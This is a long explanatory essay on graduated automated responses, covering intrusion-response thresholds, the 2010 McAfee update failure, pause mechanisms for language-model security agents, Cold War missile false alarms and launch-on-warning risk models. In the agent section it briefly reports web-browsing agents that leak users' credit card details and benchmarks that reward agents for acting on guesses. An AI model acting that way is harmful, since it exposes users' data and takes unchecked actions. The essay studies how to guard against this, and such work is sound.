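The test was easier than real defence in several ways. An intrusion began after 50 minutes on average, so attacks were far more common than on most networks. If intrusions came once a month, one would be about 870 times less likely to begin in any given 30 seconds, and the same alerts would be much weaker evidence of an attack. The attackers also followed fixed scripts, and Hammar and Stadler trained separate thresholds for each attacker, so the defender in effect had advance information about which one it faced and how many actions it would need. In the comparison with Snort, every 100 data packets that Snort dropped counted as one defensive action, and a different conversion could have changed Snort's score. The proof about rising thresholds is therefore more useful to a designer than the particular thresholds or success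 rates.

### Keeping a step reversible

A reversible action taken by mistake may still last for weeks if nobody notices. Automatic expiry limits how long it lasts. Scarfone and Mell describe systems that block a recently detected threat only temporarily.

Suppose a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm per hour and blocking a real attacker prevents 50. If blocks last until someone complains, which takes three days on average, a wrongful block does 72 units of harm, so blocking is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack exceeds 59%. If blocks expire after an hour, that threshold falls to 2%, assuming an hour is enough to defeat the attack. If nine in ten attackers come back later, a block prevents only 5 units of harm on average and the threshold rises to 17%. A responder can deal with persistent attackers by making each repeated block longer, so that only an address with a growing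 record of suspicious behaviour stays blocked for days.

Narrowing the scope of a response also reduces the harm. A system can limit one type of traffic without cutting off a whole machine, or remove an infected attachment and deliver the rest of the email. Blocking an address is often less precise than it looks because many people may share it. *Security Autonomy Matrix* also suggests limiting the number of machines a responder may act on. In one of its examples, an agent may isolate up to five workstations without approval when a high-confidence detector raises an alarm.

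Staff should test the recovery procedure before they rely on it. A backup may be unreadable, or a quarantine store may already have deleted the file. It also helps to split an irreversible action into a reversible step and a later permanent one. For old firewall rules, *Security Autonomy Matrix* proposes that an agent first turn a rule off and keep a copy, and that an engineer approve its permanent removal later. If something stops working in the meantime, staff can turn the rule back on.

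Many systems also have a simulation mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it. Scarfone and Mell recommend starting with only a few sensors and with prevention disabled, since a new system usually raises many false alarms. The trial has to be long enough to include rare but legitimate events, such as their example of a large monthly file transfer, which a two-week trial could easily miss. It must also produce enough cases, because staff who check 300 proposed blocks and find no mistakes can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such blocks would be wrong. Simulation also doesn't test whether staff could reverse a real block, which requires a separate exercise.

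### One faulty rule on thousands of machines

On April 21, 2010, McAfee released a routine update to the rules its antivirus software used to recognise malware. One rule wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many basic services, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP, the software quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. McAfee soon withdrew the update, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

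Quarantining one file looks like a minor step on the ladder. The Johns Hopkins matrix lists malware removal as a low-regret action, but that judgement depends on the file being malware. *Security Autonomy Matrix* more cautiously classes quarantine as a deletion, even though staff can normally restore the file. In the McAfee case, the quarantined copy was still on the computer, but the quarantine had disabled the connection McAfee could have used to send a remedy. A rollback is reliable only if it doesn't depend on anything the action can break.

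The number of machines mattered as much as the choice of file. If 10,000 computers make independent mistakes, a few fail each day and staff can repair them as they go, but if they all use the same faulty rule, they fail together. This common-cause error can overwhelm a repair team even if the software's average false alarm rate is very low. At half an hour per machine, repairing 10,000 computers takes 5,000 hours. If the update had gone to 1% of them first, the repairs would have taken 50 hours.

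Sending an update out in stages leaves the remaining machines without the new protection for longer, which is dangerous if the threat is spreading quickly. A limit on quarantines per hour has the same drawback, since a real outbreak also triggers alarms on thousands of machines at once. A sensible compromise is to treat ordinary programs and essential system files differently. Software can quarantine an unfamiliar download everywhere at once with little risk, but it should require independent evidence that a file has changed before it quarantines one that every computer needs to start.

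### The time that mild steps give an intruder

Starting with mild steps can also give an intruder time to do damage. Foo and colleagues cite simulations by Cohen in which 80% of attacks succeeded if defenders took ten hours to respond, and almost all succeeded if they took thirty. But the least skilled of Hammar and Stadler's scripted attackers broke into three servers and left itself a way back in within three minutes. These scripts show how much an automated attack can do before an analyst opens an alert, though not how fast real intruders are.

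This is a good argument against relying on steps that leave the threat in place, such as logging, alerting and slowing a connection. It is a weaker argument against isolation, which quickly stops an attack from spreading and is easy to reverse.

A responder also does not have to climb the ladder one rung at a time. The ladder sets how much evidence each action requires, so strong evidence can justify isolating a machine immediately. Hammar and Stadler's defender, however, could take only one action per 30-second time step. Stopping their most skilled attacker required all three actions, so the defender lost at least a minute after its first response.

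The speed of the attack should affect the thresholds too. Suppose isolating a harmless machine does 9 more units of damage than slowing its connection, while isolating a compromised one prevents 55 more units. The responder should then isolate a machine when the probability that it is compromised exceeds 0.14. If the attack moves so fast that slowing the connection barely helps, isolation might prevent 85 more units, and the threshold falls to 0.10. Faster attacks therefore justify isolating machines on weaker evidence, but in this example not on almost no evidence.

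### Language-model agents and the decision to pause

Some security teams now let AI agents built on language models read alerts and take these steps. *Security Autonomy Matrix* cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% said they used it informally, with no policy. The guide recommends setting an agent's freedom separately for each kind of action, so an agent might read logs on its own but need human approval to delete anything. It also recommends giving each permission an expiry date, so that someone has to review the agent's record before renewing the permission. The advice is reasonable, but the guide offers no experimental evidence for it, and the values in its sample table are invented.

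An agent also needs to recognise when it should not act. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that current tests teach agents not to do this, because many benchmarks check only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that correctly guesses which database record to change gets the same score as one that checked first, and an agent that stops to check may run out of steps and score nothing. The paper cites research showing that some graders of web-browsing agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots, only five directly tested whether an agent could anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three whether it could verify the results.

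Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that software around the agent block its next action when something necessary is missing. For example, an agent about to isolate a computer should ask if it does not know which of two similarly named machines the alert refers to. If it cannot confirm that the alert is still current, it should make one specific check and hand the case to a person if the check fails. If nobody has authorised it to isolate machines, it should request approval. In each case, the agent keeps the task open and records why it paused.

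The evaluation covered 144 scenarios with models from seven families. The approach blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, and its usability score was between 75% and 92% on scenarios where the action was authorised. The paper calls the evaluation preliminary and reports that designers can trade safety against usability by adjusting the system.

These results would look different where hazardous actions are rare. Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is hazardous, and the software pauses 90% of hazardous actions and 15% of safe ones. Only about 6% of its pauses would then involve a hazardous action. That may be acceptable if a pause means a quick automatic check, but if every pause requires a person's approval, people may start to approve requests without reading them.

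The method does not rely on the agent's own estimate of its confidence, which may be badly calibrated. Ordinary software can easily detect a missing machine name or permission. But an agent can have the right name, a current alert and full permission, and still isolate a healthy machine because the alert was false. An agent that responds to intrusions therefore needs an action threshold as well as precondition checks.

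## Calibrated probabilities and false warnings of missile attack

If a missile warning system put the probability of a nuclear attack at 30%, engineers would have no earlier attacks to check the figure against, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another. Intrusion detectors encounter real attacks often enough for engineers to compare the detectors' probabilities with what happened.

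### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Engineers can still check parts of the system. In their Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that American satellites look for the heat of a missile's motor and compare it with that of earlier Soviet launches. Engineers can therefore use test launches to measure how well the satellites detect a missile, and ordinary days to measure how often something else triggers a false detection.

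Sensors can correctly detect a launch that is not an attack, however. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers had to decide whether the launch the sensors had detected was an attack.

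A long quiet period puts a limit on how likely an event can be. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use the standard formula for n years without the event:

upper limit on the yearly probability = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because no false alarm started a nuclear war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, the upper limit on the probability of such a war is about 8% a year. If the true probability were any higher, 37 years without one would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The researchers concede that many readers will find this limit too high to be very useful.

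For steps in the chain that have never failed, they treat every probability as equally likely at first and then update on the record. After n cases without a failure, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2), so six cases give 1 in 8 and 1,000 cases give about 1 in 1,000. When they reduced the number of serious false alarms in their model, the system had fewer successes on its record, so the estimated chance that any one alarm would reach the country's leaders went up. This increase reflects limited evidence and does not mean that fewer false alarms make the system worse.

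A historical average may also be wrong for a particular night. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of a baseball team that has won the World Series twice in 114 years but has a one-in-six chance this year because its players are good. An officer who sees an alarm needs the probability of an attack at that moment, which depends on current politics.

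### Three conferences

The American system screened alarms through up to three conference calls. Ambiguous data led first to a missile display conference, in which duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. One post belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analyses warnings, and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to help forces survive. The third call, a missile attack conference, would add the president, but the United States is not known to have ever held one.

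Barrett and colleagues report 43 to 255 display conferences about possible threats each year from 1977 to 1983. There were either zero or two threat assessment conferences, the next level up, each year. In total there were 999 display conferences and six threat assessment conferences, a ratio of about 170 to one. These figures exclude routine conferences, such as those held when staff moved a sensor. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 alone, in addition to 78 about possible threats.

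A graduated response filters out false warnings. A display conference takes a few officers a little time, so designers can set the satellites to react to weak signals. False alarms at the second level are more distressing. On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he thought he had left.

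Even after 999 false alarms and no real ones, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such alarms are real. Officers believed the true share was far smaller, but they based this on their knowledge of Soviet intentions, not on the count. The record also has gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log errors in its own computers and communications, which its spokesmen said occurred two or three times a year. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

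### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites and radars had detected none. The missiles came from a simulation that NORAD was using to test new software, which the U.S. Space Force says was meant to run on an off-line backup system.

Many accounts blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Nobody could explain why the simulated data passed from the test into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

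*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Jimmy Carter. Some sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, as well as through NORAD. Officers at both places noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while radars that were working normally showed nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

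Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to Kimball (2019) and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. Brown's memo, however, states that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes, so his account is more reliable.

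He told Carter, too confidently, that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one case to a computer that matched a simulated target to a real one and the other to a switch in the wrong position at a station in Australia. Officers caught both errors at a display conference, and no forces reacted. NORAD later moved its software tests to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

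### A failed chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Soon a display at the Pentagon also showed submarine-launched missiles.

NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to test the line. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

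Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. By then bomber crews had started their engines. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but calling it set off further precautions. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

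The fault recurred on June 6, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find its source, and crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, states that the alarm did not reach that level.

Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account and IPS place the call in November 1979, while Kimball places it on June 3, 1980. The June date is probably right, because it fits the hour of that day's alarm and because 2,200 consists only of twos and zeros, like the chip's errors. But the figure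 of 250 does not fit that pattern, and Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are uncertain.

Official judgements of the danger also differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The known response supports Hart and Goldwater, because starting an engine is easy to reverse and was many steps short of an attack.

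### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported one American missile and later four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the warning came from satellites that had only recently entered service. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as burning rocket motors.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had still found nothing after several minutes. The radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. No missiles arrived, and engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the data with readings from a satellite in a different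 orbit.

Petrov's job was to report warnings, and others decided whether to launch, although the story is popularly told as if he alone refused to start a nuclear war. Accounts disagree about whether he kept the alarm to himself or reported it as false. General Yuri Votintsev, a senior commander of missile defence, said he was the first to hear Petrov's report.

Memos about the American incidents were written within days, but much of what people know about the Soviet one comes from what Petrov and Votintsev recalled many years later. There is good evidence that the satellites raised a false alarm and that Petrov judged it correctly. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported a real attack. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference that did not escalate further.

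### A research rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar tracked it correctly, but the rocket's speed and path resembled those of an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Russia's foreign ministry failed to pass the notice to the military.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, and submarine commanders reportedly received orders to prepare for retaliation. Further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Establishing this took about eight of the ten minutes that Russian procedure allowed for a decision.

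Barrett and colleagues know of no other false alarm that led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider immediate nuclear retaliation. The danger of this incident is disputed, since no public record shows how seriously Yeltsin considered a launch. Researchers also disagree about other incidents. Baum and colleagues cite one group who think that many came quite close to nuclear war and another researcher who thinks that none since 1945 came that close. Because of this disagreement, Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents without estimating how close each came to nuclear war.

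### Combining several sensors

Warning systems use several sensors so that one can catch another's mistakes. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, treat the probability of an attack as a degree of belief that changes with each signal. If two sensors make their errors independently, the calculation is

odds after both alarms = odds before × likelihood ratio of the first alarm × likelihood ratio of the second alarm

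Suppose each sensor has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, and two alarms multiply them by 9,801. If the probability of an attack was 1 in 100,000 beforehand, one alarm raises it to 0.1% and two raise it to 8.9%.

Now suppose that a single fault sometimes triggers both sensors, while each sensor's overall false alarm rate stays at 1%. The evidence from two alarms weakens quickly as such faults become more common.

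| Share of false alarms from the common fault | Chance that both sensors raise a false alarm | Two alarms multiply the odds by | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 9,801 | 8.9% |
| One in ten | 0.11% | 907 | 0.9% |
| Half | 0.50% | 195 | 0.2% |
| All | 1% | 98 | 0.1% |

If only one false alarm in ten comes from the common fault, the two alarms together are less than a tenth as informative as they would be if the sensors' errors were independent. If every false alarm comes from that fault, the second sensor adds nothing. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because each sensor's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in every row.

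Adding more sensors of the same kind does not solve this. If one fault sets off every sensor in one harmless case out of a thousand, no number of agreeing alarms can multiply the odds of an attack by more than a thousand. The alarms could therefore raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1%. That might justify starting bomber engines, but it would be a very weak basis for launching missiles.

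The American system reduced common-cause errors by combining satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. The command posts were less independent. In 1979, several screens showed the same attack because NORAD's computers supplied all of them, so they amounted to one alarm. The direct lines from the sensors revealed the error because they bypassed those computers.

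A sensor's silence is also evidence. With the same error rates, if a working sensor should have detected an attack by now and has not, the odds of an attack are divided by 99, so two silent sensors outweigh one alarm. But the officer has to know that the sensor is working and that the missiles would already be in its view. In Petrov's case, any missiles would at first have been outside the radar's view.

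Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck also ask what to do when the error rates are uncertain because there is little evidence for them. Suppose engineers think the two sensors are equally likely to share no faults or to share half of their false alarms. They should average the chances of a double false alarm, 0.01% and 0.50%, which gives a multiplier of only about 380. Averaging the two multipliers from the table, 9,801 and 195, would wrongly give about 5,000. A moderate suspicion of a common fault should therefore remove most of the confidence that two agreeing alarms would otherwise give.

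### Evidence that the alarm leaves out

A detector that reports "missile launch" leaves out much of what an officer knows. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles can be written as another likelihood ratio. Suppose that one real first strike in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five then divides the odds of an attack by 50. The satellite alarm had multiplied those odds by 99, so they end up only about twice what they were before the alarm.

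Political tensions that year were a reason to think an attack more likely. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO might attack under cover of an exercise. On September 1, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. If these tensions raised the starting probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the satellite alarm would raise it to 9%, and the small number of missiles would then lower it to 0.2%.

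Context should enter the calculation as the starting probability of an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radar and strategic intelligence equal weight. Any two of them could justify high confidence in an attack. During a crisis, intelligence would already indicate danger, so one false alarm from a satellite might have been enough.

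In the example, tension that makes an attack a hundred times more likely raises the probability as much as a second alarm would, but only to 9%, which is hardly high confidence. Tension also lasts for weeks and accompanies every false alarm in that time, whereas a false second alarm requires a separate radar error at the same moment as the satellite's. At the rates of 1977 to 1983, a month-long crisis would include 4 to 21 alarms serious enough for a display conference.

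Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD could count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. That is reasonable if sabotage is likely. Otherwise, a broken satellite would make the next false alarm look like confirmation of an attack.

### Could the same reasoning have dismissed a real attack?

Because every alarm was false, the outcomes of these decisions cannot show whether the officers would have recognised an attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have been right all 999 times from 1977 to 1983.

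The comparison of sensors is the more convincing argument. Engineers had built the direct lines before the 1979 alarm, and a real attack should have appeared on them, as the Soviet training launch did on American sensors in March 1980. Petrov's argument depended on a guess about American war plans. In 1995, Russian officers took a single rocket seriously because one nuclear explosion at high altitude could have blinded their radars before a larger attack. If real strikes were as likely as false alarms to begin with a few missiles, Petrov could not have used the number he saw to distinguish between them.

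Hart and Goldwater described confusion in June 1980 after the posts had recognised the error, and questioned whether crews could have handled a real attack that followed the stray data. If officers learn that half of a display's harmless readings now look like attacks, another alarm on it only doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an alarm used to multiply them by 99. Officers would have to recognise a real attack in the next few minutes almost entirely from other sensors.

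The check could also have failed by coincidence. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited in the National Security Archive's 2012 account, argued that the false alerts might have been more dangerous if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time. The satellites would then have detected real launches while NORAD's display showed an attack. The Soviet training launch that caused a threat assessment conference came only 11 weeks before the chip failed.

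After the chip failure, Strategic Air Command changed its instructions to the duty officer, who had been required to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. This made another bad chip less likely to set off an alert, but the comparison would use some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

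## Launch on warning and the pressure of a deadline

Unlike a bomber that takes off on a false alarm, a missile launched from its silo cannot turn back. But if the missile stays in the silo during a real attack, an incoming warhead may destroy it. Strategic missiles fly for only 15 to 30 minutes, so leaders who want to launch before the first warheads land must decide within minutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

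Leaders lose almost nothing by waiting until the last moment when they can launch the silo missiles before they are hit, so they should use all of that time to check the alarm. If they are still unsure then, they must either launch on the evidence they have or accept the possible loss of those missiles, which matters more or less depending on what other forces would survive.

### Three ways to respond

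Barrett and colleagues distinguish three policies. Under launch on warning, leaders can consider launching when one type of sensor, either satellites or radars, shows signs of an attack. Launch under attack requires both types to detect it. Under either policy, leaders aim to launch their missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Under the third policy, riding out an attack, they wait until it has happened and retaliate with whatever survives.

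A second sensor rules out many false alarms, but it takes time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, give these best guesses for the minutes left to decide after the required evidence arrives. The figures come from a 1986 paper by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott.

| Apparent attack | Launch on warning | Launch under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, aimed at the United States | 20.25 | 15.25 |
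| Submarine missiles, aimed at the United States | 3.25 | 0 |
| Land-based missiles, aimed at Russia | 16 | 11 |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at Russia | 0 | 0 |

Requiring two kinds of sensor to detect an attack takes up about five minutes of the time available to respond to land-based missiles, and leaves no time to respond to an attack from a submarine near the American coast. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in normal times but accept one in a crisis, when a single faulty sensor could bring a launch decision before a president. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether and when either country follows these policies.

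Other writers use the terms differently. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two kinds of prompt launch identically during the Cold War. The US government calls its current option "launch under attack".

### How an alarm outlasts the deadline

Barrett and colleagues model false alarms as arriving at random at a constant average rate. Each one leads to war only if a series of safeguards fails. To find x, the expected number of mistaken launches a year, they multiply the rate of each kind of alarm by the probability that every safeguard against it fails, then add the results. The probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

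The model includes three kinds of alarm. The first is serious enough to cause a threat assessment conference. The second causes only a display conference, but matters if it remains unresolved during a crisis. The third is a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country, and it adds little to the total.

For the lesser alarms, the model needs the chance that officers will not have identified the error by the deadline. If they have w minutes to decide and take y minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, this is

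chance of an unresolved alarm = e^(−w/y)

The most likely value of y in the model is 3.5 minutes. If American sensors seem to show land-based missiles, w is 20.25 minutes under launch on warning, and about 0.3% of false alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. If they seem to show missiles from a nearby submarine, w is 3.25 minutes, and about 40% would still be unresolved. Having 17 fewer minutes makes a false alarm nearly 130 times as likely to be unresolved at the deadline, even with equally good sensors.

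At the average rate from 1977 to 1983, the United States would have about eight such alarms in a three-week crisis. If they all looked like land-based missiles, there would be a 2.5% chance that at least one was still unresolved at the deadline. The chance would be 96% if they all looked like submarine-launched missiles. In the model, an unresolved alarm during a crisis can go to the president for a decision, but it does not start a war by itself.

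The formula assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which an alarm that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. Barrett and colleagues took this assumption from earlier modelling and would like it checked against real records. The assumption could easily be wrong, because an alarm still unresolved after ten minutes of checking is probably a hard one. Suppose nine alarms in ten take 1.7 minutes on average and the rest average 20. The overall average is still about 3.5 minutes, but the share unresolved after 20.25 minutes rises from 0.3% to 3.6%.

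### What the model estimates

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. The mean yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm was 2%. The median was 0.9%, and the 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

About half of this risk comes from crises. The model assumes that the most likely rate is one crisis every 50 years and that each lasts between 13 and 30 days, so the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis. In a second version, where leaders never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean risk falls to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

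They also tested two ways of reducing the risk. One is for each country to keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast, so that submarine missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other is to lower the alert level of the missiles half the time. The table shows the median yearly probability of a mistaken launch.

| Measure | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
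|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept far away | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Alert lowered half the time | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Moving the submarines gives officers longer to resolve each false alarm but doesn't change the number of false alarms. In the version where only crises are dangerous, moving both countries' submarines cuts the median risk from 0.003 to 0.0003. The measure works only if the other side believes the submarines have moved, which is hard to verify because submarines are built to hide. A country could also exploit that belief by bringing a submarine close for a surprise attack.

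The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from the assumption that a country at lowered alert cannot launch by mistake. Halving the time on alert therefore halves that country's share of the risk. The model also assumes that the other side cannot tell when the alert is low. If the other side learned to detect this, it would know when to attack.

### Seven years of records

Barrett and colleagues took the model's false alarm rates from seven years of American records, which were then about 30 years old, and applied the same rates to Russia. Their estimate of one crisis every 50 years counts only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

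The model's weakest inputs are the chances that a leader would launch after a false alarm. For calm times, it has one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Yeltsin did not launch. One case without a launch gives an average estimate of 1 in 3. For a crisis, the model has no cases, so the average is 1 in 2. These estimates reflect a lack of data, yet the estimated risk is proportional to them. If a leader would launch in only 1 of 30 calm-time alarms, the calm-time part of the estimated risk would be ten times lower.

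The estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of false alarms, because in the model a shorter record without failures raises the estimated danger of each alarm. After 60 threat assessment conferences that went no further, the average estimate of the chance that the next one will go further is 1 in 62. After only 30, it is 1 in 32. Halving the number of alarms therefore cuts this part of the estimated risk by only about 3%. Halving them by fixing faulty equipment would probably reduce the actual risk by much more.

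Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to specific values. They suspect that some inputs are too high, but the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail. The finding that more time greatly reduces the danger is more reliable than the 2% figure, because it depends mainly on officers resolving most false alarms within minutes, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

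The model includes only wars that start by mistake. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, points out that choosing an alert status involves a tradeoff between risks. A change that prevents mistaken launches could make a deliberate attack more likely.

### What prompt launch adds

In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp argue that the option to launch early changes the decision only when the warning is false. If the attack is real, the United States will retaliate whether or not it launches before the warheads land. If there is no attack, waiting will reveal the mistake, while launching will start a war. Launching early also cannot save any Americans from the attack, since the incoming missiles are already in flight.

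The argument depends on enough weapons surviving an attack. Montoya and Kemp simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each 10,000 times. They assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted another incoming warhead. Both assumptions favour the attacker. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived one that used every deployed Russian ballistic missile. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and hundreds more for its bombers.

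They then compared these survivors with the targets. Destroying Russia's nuclear forces would take about 300 of the 400 silo missiles, leaving 100 for other targets. If Russia attacked with all its ballistic missiles, its silos would be empty, so the United States would no longer need those 300 and would have about 102 surviving missiles for the other targets. This reasoning holds only for the largest attack. An attack with one warhead per silo would use 400 of the roughly 1,400 warheads in that scenario, and many of Russia's remaining missiles would still be worth targeting. The 205 surviving U.S. missiles would then be too few for the original plan without help from the submarines.

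Launching without waiting makes sense only if the probability of a real attack is above C ÷ (C + d), where C is the harm of launching on a false alarm and d is the loss from waiting in a real attack. If starting a nuclear war by mistake were 99 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a war that had already begun, the threshold would be 99%. Even if a crisis had already raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000, alarms from two independent sensors with the error rates in the last section would raise it only to about 91%, which is below the threshold.

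Two sensors that correctly detect a missile also cannot show whether it carries an armed warhead. Montoya and Kemp note that Russia has test-fired unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, a base where it also keeps armed ones. An unarmed missile launched from there by accident could pass both checks. Only a nuclear explosion would confirm that the missile was armed, and it would come after the deadline.

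### The case for keeping the option

Supporters of prompt launch value it mainly as a deterrent. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) argues that adversaries cannot be sure of destroying American silo missiles, because the missiles could launch before the incoming warheads arrive. In a 1970 document published by the National Security Archive, Harold Brown, who later became defense secretary, likewise wrote that the possibility of prompt launch would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive".

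This benefit comes from the enemy's uncertainty, so a country can gain much of it without intending to launch early. A 1975 report from RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, recommended developing the capability for its deterrent value but not announcing a policy of using it. It concluded that saving the silo missiles was not important enough to justify committing to a launch. President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear war planning stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure.

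A bluff of this kind is still dangerous, because the missiles, procedures and crews have to be ready for a prompt launch, and a frightened leader might use them. If mistaken and deliberate nuclear wars are equally bad, the option is worthwhile only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes mistaken launches. At the median of Barrett and colleagues' model, it would have to prevent nearly one attack a century. At the lower end of their 90% interval, one attack in 5,000 years would be enough. There is no record from which to estimate how many attacks the option prevents, so evidence about false alarms is not enough to settle the dispute.

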